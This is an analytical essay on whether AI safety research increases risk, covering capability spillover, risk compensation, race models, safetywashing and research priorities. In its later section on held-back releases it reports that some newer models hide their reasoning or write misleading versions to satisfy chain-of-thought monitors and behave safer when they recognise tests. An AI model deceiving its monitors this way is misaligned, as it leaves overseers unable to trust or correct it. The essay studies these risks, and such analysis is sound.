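They began with the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so a single number can capture most of the differences between them. To find it, Ren and colleagues put all the tests on a common scale and applied principal component analysis. This method chooses weights *w* so that the sum

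*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

varies as much as possible from one model to another, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. Each *z* is a model's score on one test, and the sum is the model's capabilities component. The researchers then ranked the models by this component and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

About half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capabilities. They included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Tests of bias were much less correlated. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous.

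Small choices in a test's design can decide which group it falls into. For example, researchers commonly measure calibration (whether a model is as confident as it should be) with either calibration error or the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Suppose one model is 90% confident in each answer and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated and have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better. The first model scores better only because it is right more often, so a developer can improve a model's Brier score without improving its calibration.

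These correlations don't show that safety research causes capability gains, because larger models with more training may do better on both kinds of test. To test for causation, researchers would have to apply a safety method to one model and measure its capabilities before and after. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-4 in 2023, and the model's average exam score was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. By that measure, RLHF had almost no effect on capabilities. Habryka may still be right that RLHF helped bring billions of dollars into AI, since benchmarks can't measure an effect that comes through investment.

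A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capabilities. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, whatever the reason. But a high correlation does suggest that companies will improve the score without help from safety researchers. A low correlation also needs careful interpretation, because the safety score itself may be wrong. Goodfire researchers reported in May 2026 that models look safer than they are when they recognise a test and say so.

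### How large is the spillover?

Christiano has proposed a simple way to estimate the harm by multiplying three numbers: the size of the safety workforce relative to the whole AI workforce; how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities, compared with someone who works on them directly; and how much worse it is to advance capabilities by a month than it is good to advance safety by a month. With values of 1–10%, 10% and 10, the harm comes to 1–10% of the benefit. After some corrections, his estimate was about 1%. He also thought that avoiding the riskiest 30% of safety topics would reduce the field's output by much more than 30%, because researchers would crowd into the topics that remained.

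He and his critics disagree mostly about the second number, which he puts at a tenth. He says many people in the safety community seem to put it at one, or even ten for good alignment work. They may be thinking of RLHF, an unusually fruitful idea from a very small group.

The effect on timing is easy to work out roughly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

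(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Suppose the 600 technical safety researchers work alongside 10,000 capabilities researchers, and that better algorithms account for 70% of AI progress. The 10,000 is a round number chosen for illustration, and the 70% is the midpoint of the 60–80% range that *My picture of the present in AI* suggests.

| A safety researcher's contribution to capabilities, relative to a capabilities researcher's | Increase in overall AI progress | Time gained per year |
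|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.2% | Under 1 day |
| Equal | 2.3% | 8 days |
| Ten times | 21% | 75 days |

Safety researchers produce ideas, not computer chips, so their effect on capabilities depends partly on how much progress comes from algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

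If Kaplan is right, spillovers of ideas matter more than they would if progress came mainly from larger computers. But the estimates depend far more on how useful safety researchers' ideas are for capabilities than on how much of progress comes from ideas. Halving the algorithmic share to 35% would halve every figure in the table, whereas the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 90.

Much algorithmic progress also has little to do with the kind of ideas safety researchers publish. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Safety researchers spend little time collecting and filtering web pages. However, the experiment covered only pretraining,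 so it didn't measure the effect of RLHF, which is applied later.

A few large ideas may also account for much of the rest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which most language models now use. In small experiments, the Transformer did as well as an LSTM given six times as much computing power. In experiments a hundred times larger, the advantage was 28-fold, and at the scale of the original Transformer it was an estimated 91-fold. If progress depends on a few ideas like this, an average per researcher can be badly misleading, because most safety projects may contribute nothing to capabilities while one contributes more than all the others together. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some innovations have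 little or no benefit in small models, so the researchers who find such an idea may not notice its value.

However, companies may now find a missing idea sooner than they would have in 2017. Tadepalli discusses an estimate by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic's research has sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. He puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic also had more computing power for experiments. Even on his figure, AI systems do much of the work of inventing and testing new methods, so an idea that a safety researcher keeps private is more likely to turn up elsewhere within months.

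Safety policy can also redirect capabilities research. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set common limits on pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the data behind the proposal but warned that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to look for better ways to train. Anthropic would rather base the limits on several measures, including what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI.

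## Does safety work make risky deployment acceptable?

A safety method can add to the danger without making any model more capable, if it leads a developer to build or release a system that they would otherwise have held back. This can happen when the method works well, because the developer may use the extra safety to justify a more powerful system. It can also happen when the method works badly but still reassures the staff, customers and lawmakers who might have objected.

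Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. A driver with a seatbelt may go a little faster, and a cyclist with a helmet may ride closer to traffic. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying competition between AI developers, says that in most cases the extra risk cancels only part of the safety benefit. It expects the extra risk to cancel more of the benefit in AI, because a cautious company can lose to a less cautious rival.

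### The safety-performance tradeoff

In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), Trager, Bova and colleagues ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI systems. In their model, each developer faces a curve showing how safe a system can be at each level of performance, and stronger systems are less safe. The developer picks a point on the curve, accepting some danger in return for a better chance of beating its rivals.

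A safety breakthrough makes systems of any given strength less risky. Risk would fall if developers kept building systems of the same strength. But because they can now get more performance for the same risk, they build stronger systems, and this can cancel out the entire safety gain.

A toy version shows how. Suppose a developer chooses how powerful to make a system, *p*, and the chance of disaster is *h* × *p*, where *h* is the hazard that each unit of power adds. The system is worth *p* to the developer if all goes well and nothing if there is a disaster. The developer therefore maximises

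*p*(1 − *hp*).

The developer's best choice is *p* = 1/(2*h*), which makes the chance of disaster *h* × 1/(2*h*), or 50%, whatever the value of *h*. If *h* is 0.1, the developer builds a system with a power of 5. If researchers halve *h* to 0.05, the developer builds one with a power of 10, which doubles its expected profit but leaves the chance of disaster at 50%.

Now suppose nobody can yet build a system with a power above 8, because there aren't enough chips or good ideas. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary. With *h* at 0.05, the developer would like a power of 10 but has to stop at 8, so the chance of disaster is 0.05 × 8, or 40%. Any further fall in *h* lowers the risk in proportion, so halving *h* again, to 0.025, brings the risk down to 20%.

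In the example, researchers have to cut *h* from 0.1 to 0.0625 before the risk changes at all. A small safety programme may therefore remove none of the risk, which is awkward for the cheap-hedge argument, because its supporters usually assume that such a programme removes a little. The model also oddly implies that safety research is most useful when developers are reckless, because reckless developers are already at the boundary and can't respond by building something stronger, as cautious developers can.

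Today's leading companies seem to have that room, at least in what they release. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. A safety breakthrough could therefore quickly lead to the release of a stronger model.

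The toy example includes the chance of a disaster but not its size. If the damage grows in proportion to the system's power, the expected damage is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 at the start and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 after researchers halve *h*, so the world is worse off even though disaster has become less likely. If a disaster would kill everyone in either case, the system's power doesn't affect the damage, and the fall in probability from 50% to 40% is a real gain.

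### When could the total risk rise?

In some versions of the model, a safety breakthrough raises the chance of disaster. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It happens only if the breakthrough works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the competition.

The first condition matters a good deal. Suppose researchers in the toy example halve the hazard only for systems with a power of up to 5. The developer's best choice is still 5, because stronger systems are as dangerous as before, so the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 25%. Many real safeguards are probably like this. A monitor that catches today's models when they misbehave may be fooled by a cleverer model, so a sensible developer wouldn't rely on it with such a model.

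For a safeguard that does work at every level, the result depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose:

| The developer's position | Chance of disaster at *h* = 0.1 | Chance of disaster at *h* = 0.05 | Share of the safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains *p* and has nothing else to lose | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gains *p* and has an existing business worth 5 that a disaster would destroy | 25% | 37.5% | 200% |
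| Gains *p*/(1 + *p*), so extra power is worth less and less | 23% | 18% | 55% |

The developer in the second row starts out cautious because it has a lot to lose, and becomes bolder as the hazard falls. The developer in the third row behaves like the driver with the seatbelt and offsets about half of the gain. Leading AI companies resemble the second developer in having large businesses to protect. They may also resemble the third, if customers won't pay much more for improvements to a model that is already good enough for their work. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and a small change to the assumptions turns a gain into a loss, so the toy example can't establish whether the net effect is a gain or a loss.

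*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two rival states instead of companies. It finds that when the rivals aren't yet using the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or even reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer. The table shows the same pattern, with the danger coming from systems that developers have not yet deployed.

The web app's model also leaves out one way safety research might do harm at the performance boundary. Research can push the boundary outwards by making stronger systems possible, as RLHF arguably did. Modeling Cooperation accepts that this would lead to some risk compensation at the boundary too, though probably less than when companies operate far below it.

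### How competition affects the risks developers take

Whether a developer cuts corners depends on how much it gains from a small lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states that race to build a dangerous technology. Each has some research capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance, *k*, is its capability minus *s*. If it wins, the technology works with probability *s* and causes a disaster that hurts both states otherwise. The chance that state 1 wins is

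exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If it is zero, luck determines the winner, and if it is very large, the state that performs better is almost certain to win.

Two equally capable states that both choose full safety each have a 50% chance of winning. In this example, the loser gets nothing, and one state considers cutting its safety to 0.8. If *m* is 1, the cut raises its chance of winning to 55%, but the 20% chance of disaster leaves it only a 44% chance of winning safely, so cutting safety is a mistake. If *m* is 10, the cut raises its chance of winning to 88% and its chance of winning safely to 70%, so the temptation to cut safety is strong.

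Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that even moderate uncertainty about the path of development can discourage reckless racing. They offer this as a reason why leading AI companies that know they are close to one another still spend a lot on safety. Their findings also matter for AI testers, who often publish how capable each company's models are. In their model of the race, openness about capabilities improves safety unless the race is highly decisive, in which case rivals who learn that they are close cut corners to get ahead. The researchers warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

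The number of competitors may matter too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed and the chance of doom rises.

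When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, each keeps racing even though it expects the technology to do more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda, quoted in UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit every firm whether or not it took part, so each "may as well participate" and hope to win.

In their model, extra resources always bring the technology sooner, but they lower the chance of doom when there are few firms and raise it when there are many. Safety research that lets firms make models safe with less money or computing power would act much like extra resources, so it might help in a concentrated industry and do harm in a crowded one.

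Models of this kind reach different results, though, because they make different assumptions about what the players choose and what they win. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. Neither this result nor the earlier one is enough to justify giving a percentage for risk compensation.

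Some models even show the opposite of risk compensation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms risk disaster only when their technology is ahead of what is currently safe, and the safe level rises over time. Faster safety progress makes the firms more inclined to pace themselves instead of racing, presumably because they don't have to wait as long for safety to catch up. But each firm may still race because the other does.

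*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that safety work helps in a race but isn't enough on its own. In its scenario, three companies race through the period in which AI goes from automating engineering to surpassing human scientists. In the baseline, they put 5% of their computing power into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If every company had to put in 25%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. If they instead faced the same limit on the share of computing power they put into capability research, the period would stretch from 18 months to 69 and the chance would fall to 4.1%. These figures depend on assumed inputs and aren't forecasts, but they suggest that speed matters more than the safety budget.

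*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides a little evidence from people, who played a simplified AI race in which unsafe choices brought faster progress. Their unsafe choices depended on the state of the competition, not on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. If developers behave the same way, making AI safer won't in itself make them more reckless. But a safety method that helps one company pull ahead might still make the others more reckless because they had fallen behind. The evidence is weak, since volunteers in an experiment have much less at stake than a company, but it counts against the toy example, in which the developer responds only to the level of risk.

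### When a developer decides whether to release

Risk compensation, as modelled so far, affects how powerful a system a developer chooses to build. A related argument applies when a developer is deciding whether to release an existing system.

Suppose developers will release a system if they think its chance of causing a catastrophe is below 10%, while society as a whole would accept only 1%. Such a gap is likely because developers collect the profits but bear only a small part of the loss. If a new model carries a 15% risk, its developer holds it back. If safety researchers then cut the risk to 8%, the developer releases it, and the world faces an 8% risk that it would otherwise have avoided.

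| Risk before the research | Risk after it | What the developer does | Effect on the risk the world faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 8% | Releases a model it would have held back | Rises by 8 points |
| 15% | 0.5% | Releases a model it would have held back | Rises by 0.5 points, which society would accept |
| 9% | 4% | Releases the model in either case | Falls by 5 points |
| 30% | 15% | Holds the model back in either case | No change |

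So the same kind of research can do harm, do good or have no effect, depending on how high the risk is before and after it. It does unacceptable harm when it brings the risk below the developer's limit but not below society's.

The 8 points in the first row also depend on a generous assumption, which is that a model the developer holds back is harmless. A rival might release something equally dangerous. If there is a probability *q* that this happens, the risk without the research is 15% × *q*, assuming the rival's model is no safer, and the research raises the risk only if

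15% × *q* < 8%,

that is, if *q* is below about 53%. The leading companies have often matched one another's models within months, so *q* could easily be higher than that. If the rival adopted the new method as well, which is likely if researchers publish it, the research would do more good still.

A company can also use a model internally without releasing it. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most alarming incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. If internal use already carried a 5% risk, the release would add 3 percentage points, not 8.

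The argument is strongest when a system gives no warning before it fails badly. An AI assistant that often deletes its customers' files won't sell, so the developer has to keep it off the market until researchers fix the fault. Everyone gains if the fix also removes a rarer and more dangerous fault, but otherwise it lets the developer sell a product that is still dangerous. Work on everyday reliability seems the most likely to cause this problem. The problem is less serious if failures vary widely in severity, because the developer and its customers would then notice moderate failures before a very severe one.

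Testing has the opposite effect when it reveals more risk than the developer expected. If a developer believes a model carries an 8% risk and an accurate test shows the risk is 15%, the developer holds the model back. But a test that misses the danger may lead the developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

The obvious remedy is to bring the developer's risk limit closer to society's. If the law allowed only releases with a risk below 1%, cutting the risk from 15% to 8% would not permit a release, and researchers could keep working until the system was safe enough. A regulator can't measure such risks precisely, but even a rough limit would make the outcome in the first row of the table less likely. As with the uneven-adoption argument, the way to address this possible harm from research is to do more policy work.

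### Safetywashing

A developer can also make a release acceptable by making a system look safer than it is. This practice is called safetywashing, after greenwashing, and it can involve ordinary products as well as capability gains. In the classic example of greenwashing, a hotel asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet when its real aim is to cut its laundry bill.

An AI company can make itself look safer than it is in several ways. It can use the word "safety" to mean stopping a chatbot from giving offence. It can publicise a safety team that has no power to stop a release. It can choose tests that its models will do well on anyway, which is easy because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability.

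Different kinds of safety work may reassure different groups. A researcher worried about AI may join a company because of its safety team, and so lend it skill and respectability. A business customer may take a published test result as proof that a model is reliable. A legislator may decide that the industry has the problem under control and turn to other issues.

Safetywashing doesn't require bad faith, and the accusation is easy to abuse. Unlike a factory's emissions, the safety of an advanced AI system has no agreed measure. Some researchers consider extinction far-fetched and sincerely think that faulty medical software or badly designed weapons are the main safety problem. Calling their work safetywashing only expresses disagreement with them. Making a model inoffensive may also teach developers something about controlling more dangerous behaviour.

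A fairer question is whether companies keep their promises. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well they had kept them, from 83.3% for the best company to 13.3% for the worst. Twelve of the 16 companies got credit for advancing safety research, but only five got credit for reporting their safety evaluations. Research is good in itself, but outsiders need the evaluations to judge whether a particular model is fit for release.

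A low score doesn't prove that a company made its promises for show, because some commitments were vague and some were a poor fit for certain companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends clearer promises that suit each company's role and that the public can check.

### Do voluntary measures weaken support for regulation?

Voluntary safety measures that lead people to stop demanding a law may do more harm by preventing it than they do good directly. The best evidence for this comes from environmental politics. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation.

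In Malhotra (2019), the researchers first asked people how much they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described what companies might do voluntarily and asked again. The voluntary programme could be deep, with 70% recycled content in the packaging, or shallow, with 30%. It could also be broad, with every company taking part, or narrow, with only half.

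In simulations based on the results, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when every company adopted the shallow programme, and 4% when every company adopted the deep one. The shallow programme thus achieved about four fifths of the political effect with less than half the recycled content. Malhotra suggests that people care more about how many companies take part than about what the companies do, perhaps because an industry-wide programme looks like a real substitute for a law.

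On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed an agreement of this kind, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In his model, it does nothing to slow the race because each company still gains as much as before from going faster, although the audits may lower the risk in other ways.

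The closest experiments on AI don't directly test whether safety work would affect the public as the packaging programme did. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation. This shows that reassurance can weaken the demand for rules on AI, but the messages weren't about catastrophic risk, and they weren't promises by companies.

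Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked more than 14,000 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but government to company control by only about 3. The preference for government was clear in Germany, Britain, China and the United States, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards the companies.

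On average, respondents rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale. Many people therefore seem to want *some* control over AI without feeling strongly about who exercises it, and they might well settle for an industry programme. The experiment didn't test this, because no respondent was told that companies had already acted.

Americans, however, are suspicious of the industry's motives. In Verasight's 2026 poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of adults said that the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly for the companies' benefit, while 9% said they were mainly to protect the public. Four in five would let the federal government block the release of a system it found to be a risk. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026 found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government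 had done too little to regulate AI. People this distrustful of the companies may be harder to placate than those in the packaging experiments.

The accord doesn't seem to have placated Congress either, since three serious AI bills were before it two months later. The accord may still have had some effect, because the break-in at Hugging Face was pushing legislators towards regulation, and they might have moved faster without the accord. But the bills suggest that a voluntary programme is only one influence among many, and probably not the largest.

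Suppose a strict law would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and has a 30% chance of passing, while a voluntary programme would lower the risk by 0.1 points. Ignoring any overlap between the two, the programme does net harm if it cuts the law's chance of passing below 20%. An effect as large as the one in Malhotra's simulations would easily do that. If the programme cut the chance only to 28%, it would still do much more good than harm, and it might make a good law easier to write, since officials could copy the parts that worked.

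### Releases that companies held back

Safety work has in some cases led a company to delay or limit a release, which would seldom happen if it mostly served to excuse risky ones. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic could make that decision only after its testers had found out how skilled the model was, so the restriction is a fairly clear benefit of safety work. A sceptic might add that a company can also benefit from announcing that it has built a model too powerful to sell.

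Other cases look more like the deployment threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or similar weapons, and its policy required stricter protections for such a model. Anthropic had already prepared those protections, so it released the model with them in place. Without years of safety work, the policy might have kept the model off the market, or Anthropic might never have adopted such a policy. Whether the release was good depends on how well the protections work and whether customers would otherwise have used a rival's model with weaker protections.

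Companies can also change their limits. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous abilities, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that any such change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and would announce the change. Even so, this is the kind of response to competition that Trager and colleagues had in mind, and it weakens the assumption that a developer's limit is fixed.

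More recently, the pressure has been towards stricter rules. OpenAI told Mills in November 2026 that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security, and that it might hold back again even when doing so was costly. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither said how long the delays were or would be.

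More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several people feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

Much of the alarm comes from safety research. For some years, developers have monitored models by having them write out their reasoning, which a person or another program checks for signs of bad intentions. People familiar with the newest models told Mills that some of these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the monitors. Researchers could notice this only because they were looking. Safety teams are therefore not keeping the staff calm, which suggests that this is not their purpose.

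But the same finding supports one of the critics' worries. A company that relied on written reasoning as a safeguard while it worked may have built stronger models on the assumption that it would keep working. One researcher told Mills that once models can trick their makers, many current methods "sort of go out the window". A safeguard that weakens as models improve is harmless only if developers stop relying on it in time.

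Some people inside and outside the companies have suggested keeping future models for internal use only. This would avoid a harmful release but leave the dangers of internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". A model that helps to build its successor, or that has access to the company's own computers, can do serious damage before any customer sees it, and safety requirements that apply only at release would not prevent that.

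A company that stops on its own also has to worry about its rivals. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two firms that would each prefer to stop once the risk is high enough, provided the other stops too.

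In their model, the outcome depends on how quickly each firm can tell that the other has stopped. If both can tell immediately, neither goes beyond a certain point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster, since a firm that stopped would lose ground long before its rival could follow. Both also race to disaster, no matter what they can observe, when each strongly suspects that the other would never stop.

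Audits could therefore be useful even if they didn't make any particular AI model safer. If outside auditors could confirm that a company had paused its training, its rivals would have less reason to continue theirs. The accord's audits cover safety controls, not the speed of development, so they would have to be extended to confirm a pause. Even then, better monitoring doesn't always help. In the model, when trust is neither high nor low, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Both are willing to stop without waiting only when detection is faster still.

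## Does safety work put researchers on the wrong problems?

Safety research can be harmless and still waste talent, because able researchers are scarce. If 50 of them spend five years preparing for a kind of AI that nobody builds, the field loses 250 researcher-years of more useful work. A field also wastes talent if it keeps using a method long after it stops looking promising. Neither kind of waste makes a catastrophe more likely than if the researchers had done no research. But some people whom safety organisations train or employ later leave to advance capabilities, and that can make a catastrophe more likely.

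### MIRI's theory of agents

The best-known example of research that may have suited the wrong kind of AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how a system could reason and pursue goals reliably. Nobody then knew how people would build highly capable AI, so Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, chose problems that they expected almost any such system to face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They also wanted problems that few others were studying, and tools that would specifically help people build safe systems, a sensible precaution against capability spillover.

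One of their problems starts from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. An ideal predictor observes a stream of ones and zeros, considers every computer program that could have produced it, and gives more weight to the shorter programs. But this predictor is outside the world it observes. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world, and its actions change what it sees next. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the right theory would be for a system that is part of its own environment. They hoped the answer would do for AI what Claude Shannon did for computer chess in 1950, when he described an ideal player that searches through a tree of possible moves.

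Companies built language models without any such theory, but MIRI did not ignore machine learning. A year before the Transformer appeared, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that about half of its research time would go to aligning advanced learning systems. From 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into a more engineering-heavy programme, which Nate Soares said in 2020 had "largely failed". In 2023 it prioritised policy and public communication, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. MIRI (2024) then announced that the agent foundations team would leave, because Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that such work would yield significant results in time.

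That judgement depends on the time available, and the theory might still have proved useful if powerful AI had been fifty years away. In the discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), Duncan Sabien, an employee giving a personal view, said agent foundations had been a "slam dunk" at the time, because many of its ideas have become basic to how people discuss AI agents. He thought a later research push, in 2020 and 2021, had also been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. An employee is likely to judge MIRI's work favourably, and an idea can shape how people discuss AI without making any system safer.

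A critic in the same discussion complained that MIRI's leaders had drawn the same conclusions about neural networks as about the hand-written programs they once had in mind. Sabien replied that the danger comes from a system's power and its goals, however people build it. If he's right, MIRI was working on the right problem. But if a theory is general enough to cover both kinds of system, developers may learn very little from it about the ones they are training.

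### The bet on language models

Most safety researchers now make the opposite bet and study existing systems. Steven Byrnes (2025) guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that more than 95% of people in the field think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. In a field of about 1,100 people, that would leave fewer than 55 who expect something else. Byrnes belongs to the minority and didn't do a survey, so the figure could easily be off.

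Counts by topic are also rough, but they too show a concentration on current models. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30–60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, which uses simple tools to solve particular safety problems in today's models. As many people may work on that one branch as on all the alternatives to language models. The podcaster Robert Wiblin said in 2025 that interpretability as a whole had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Goodfire guessed fewer than 150 that year, but counted only people working full time.

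Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a different algorithm than the one behind language models, closer to the one in the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and people invented farming, computers and rockets with a single brain design. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text. He thinks this will prevent them from ever doing some things people can do, such as building a billion-dollar company from scratch without help.

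If Byrnes is right, researchers will get very little notice. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system of the new kind, and that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes expects the step to take at most two calendar years, and possibly no time at all. Researchers would therefore have to prepare while the new approach still looked unimportant.

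Byrnes also thinks the focus on language models has a political downside. When campaigners attack language models, researchers trying to replace them with something more powerful can agree and present themselves as allies. He says almost everyone he can think of who does this research already describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness", and he considers them sincere but mistaken.

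The most obvious objection is that so much money depends on AI that someone would already have found a much better algorithm. Byrnes admits that such late discoveries are rare but gives examples, including wheels on suitcases. Another is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. A related objection is that language models will find the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes expects them to remain research aids, like search engines, but AI systems already do much of the work of inventing and testing new methods at companies such as Anthropic. Byrnes adds that the greater danger would come after the discovery, whoever made it. At the end of 2025, he conceded in *My AGI safety research* that language models hadn't levelled off yet.

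Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is necessary, and asks how soon it might come. The essay uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about as long again. In the usual version, the chance that it lasts at least another *t* years is

*a* / (*a* + *t*).

The Transformer is nine years old, so there is a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. The essay predicts that this advance will still use deep learning and continue from wherever language models stop improving, so many of today's methods for testing and monitoring neural networks might still work. *My research agenda and work* takes a position between this one and Byrnes's, predicting that the first AI capable of taking control will be a language model with added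 systems for continuous learning and for managing its own plans. Research on current models would help with such a system but would miss the new difficulties those additions create.

### How many researchers should prepare for the less likely paradigm?

Suppose there is an 80% chance that powerful AI will come from paradigm A and a 20% chance that it will come from paradigm B, and that work on one is useless for the other. If a share *x* of researchers works on A, the field should choose *x* to maximise

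0.8 · *f*(*x*) + 0.2 · *f*(1 − *x*),

where *f* is the value of having that share of researchers on the paradigm that turns out to be right. The answer depends on how quickly extra researchers become less useful. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the researchers adds the same value. The best split satisfies

0.8 / *x* = 0.2 / (1 − *x*),

so 80% should work on A and 20% on B. If the value grows with the square root of the number of researchers, it takes four times as many to do twice as much good. The condition becomes

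0.8 / √*x* = 0.2 / √(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* / (1 − *x*) = 16, or about 94% on A and 6% on B.

For a field of 600 technical researchers, the best number to put on B is:

| Chance that A is right | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 300 |
| 80% | 120 | 35 |
| 90% | 60 | 7 |
| 95% | 30 | 2 |

A field with 95% of its researchers on language models could be making the right choice. That split is ideal for someone who is 95% confident in language models if returns are logarithmic, or only 81% confident if returns follow a square root.

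A wrong split may not be disastrous. If the chance of A is 80% and returns are logarithmic, a 95/5 split does as much good as an ideal split of a workforce 13% smaller. For 600 researchers, that is a serious waste, equivalent to losing 78 people, but it leaves the equivalent of 522 doing useful work.

The case for specialists on B is weaker if work on A carries over to B, or if people can switch once B begins to look promising, but stronger if Byrnes is right that they would have almost no time to switch. He argues that different researchers should prepare for different kinds of AI, and that far too few are preparing for the kind he focuses on.

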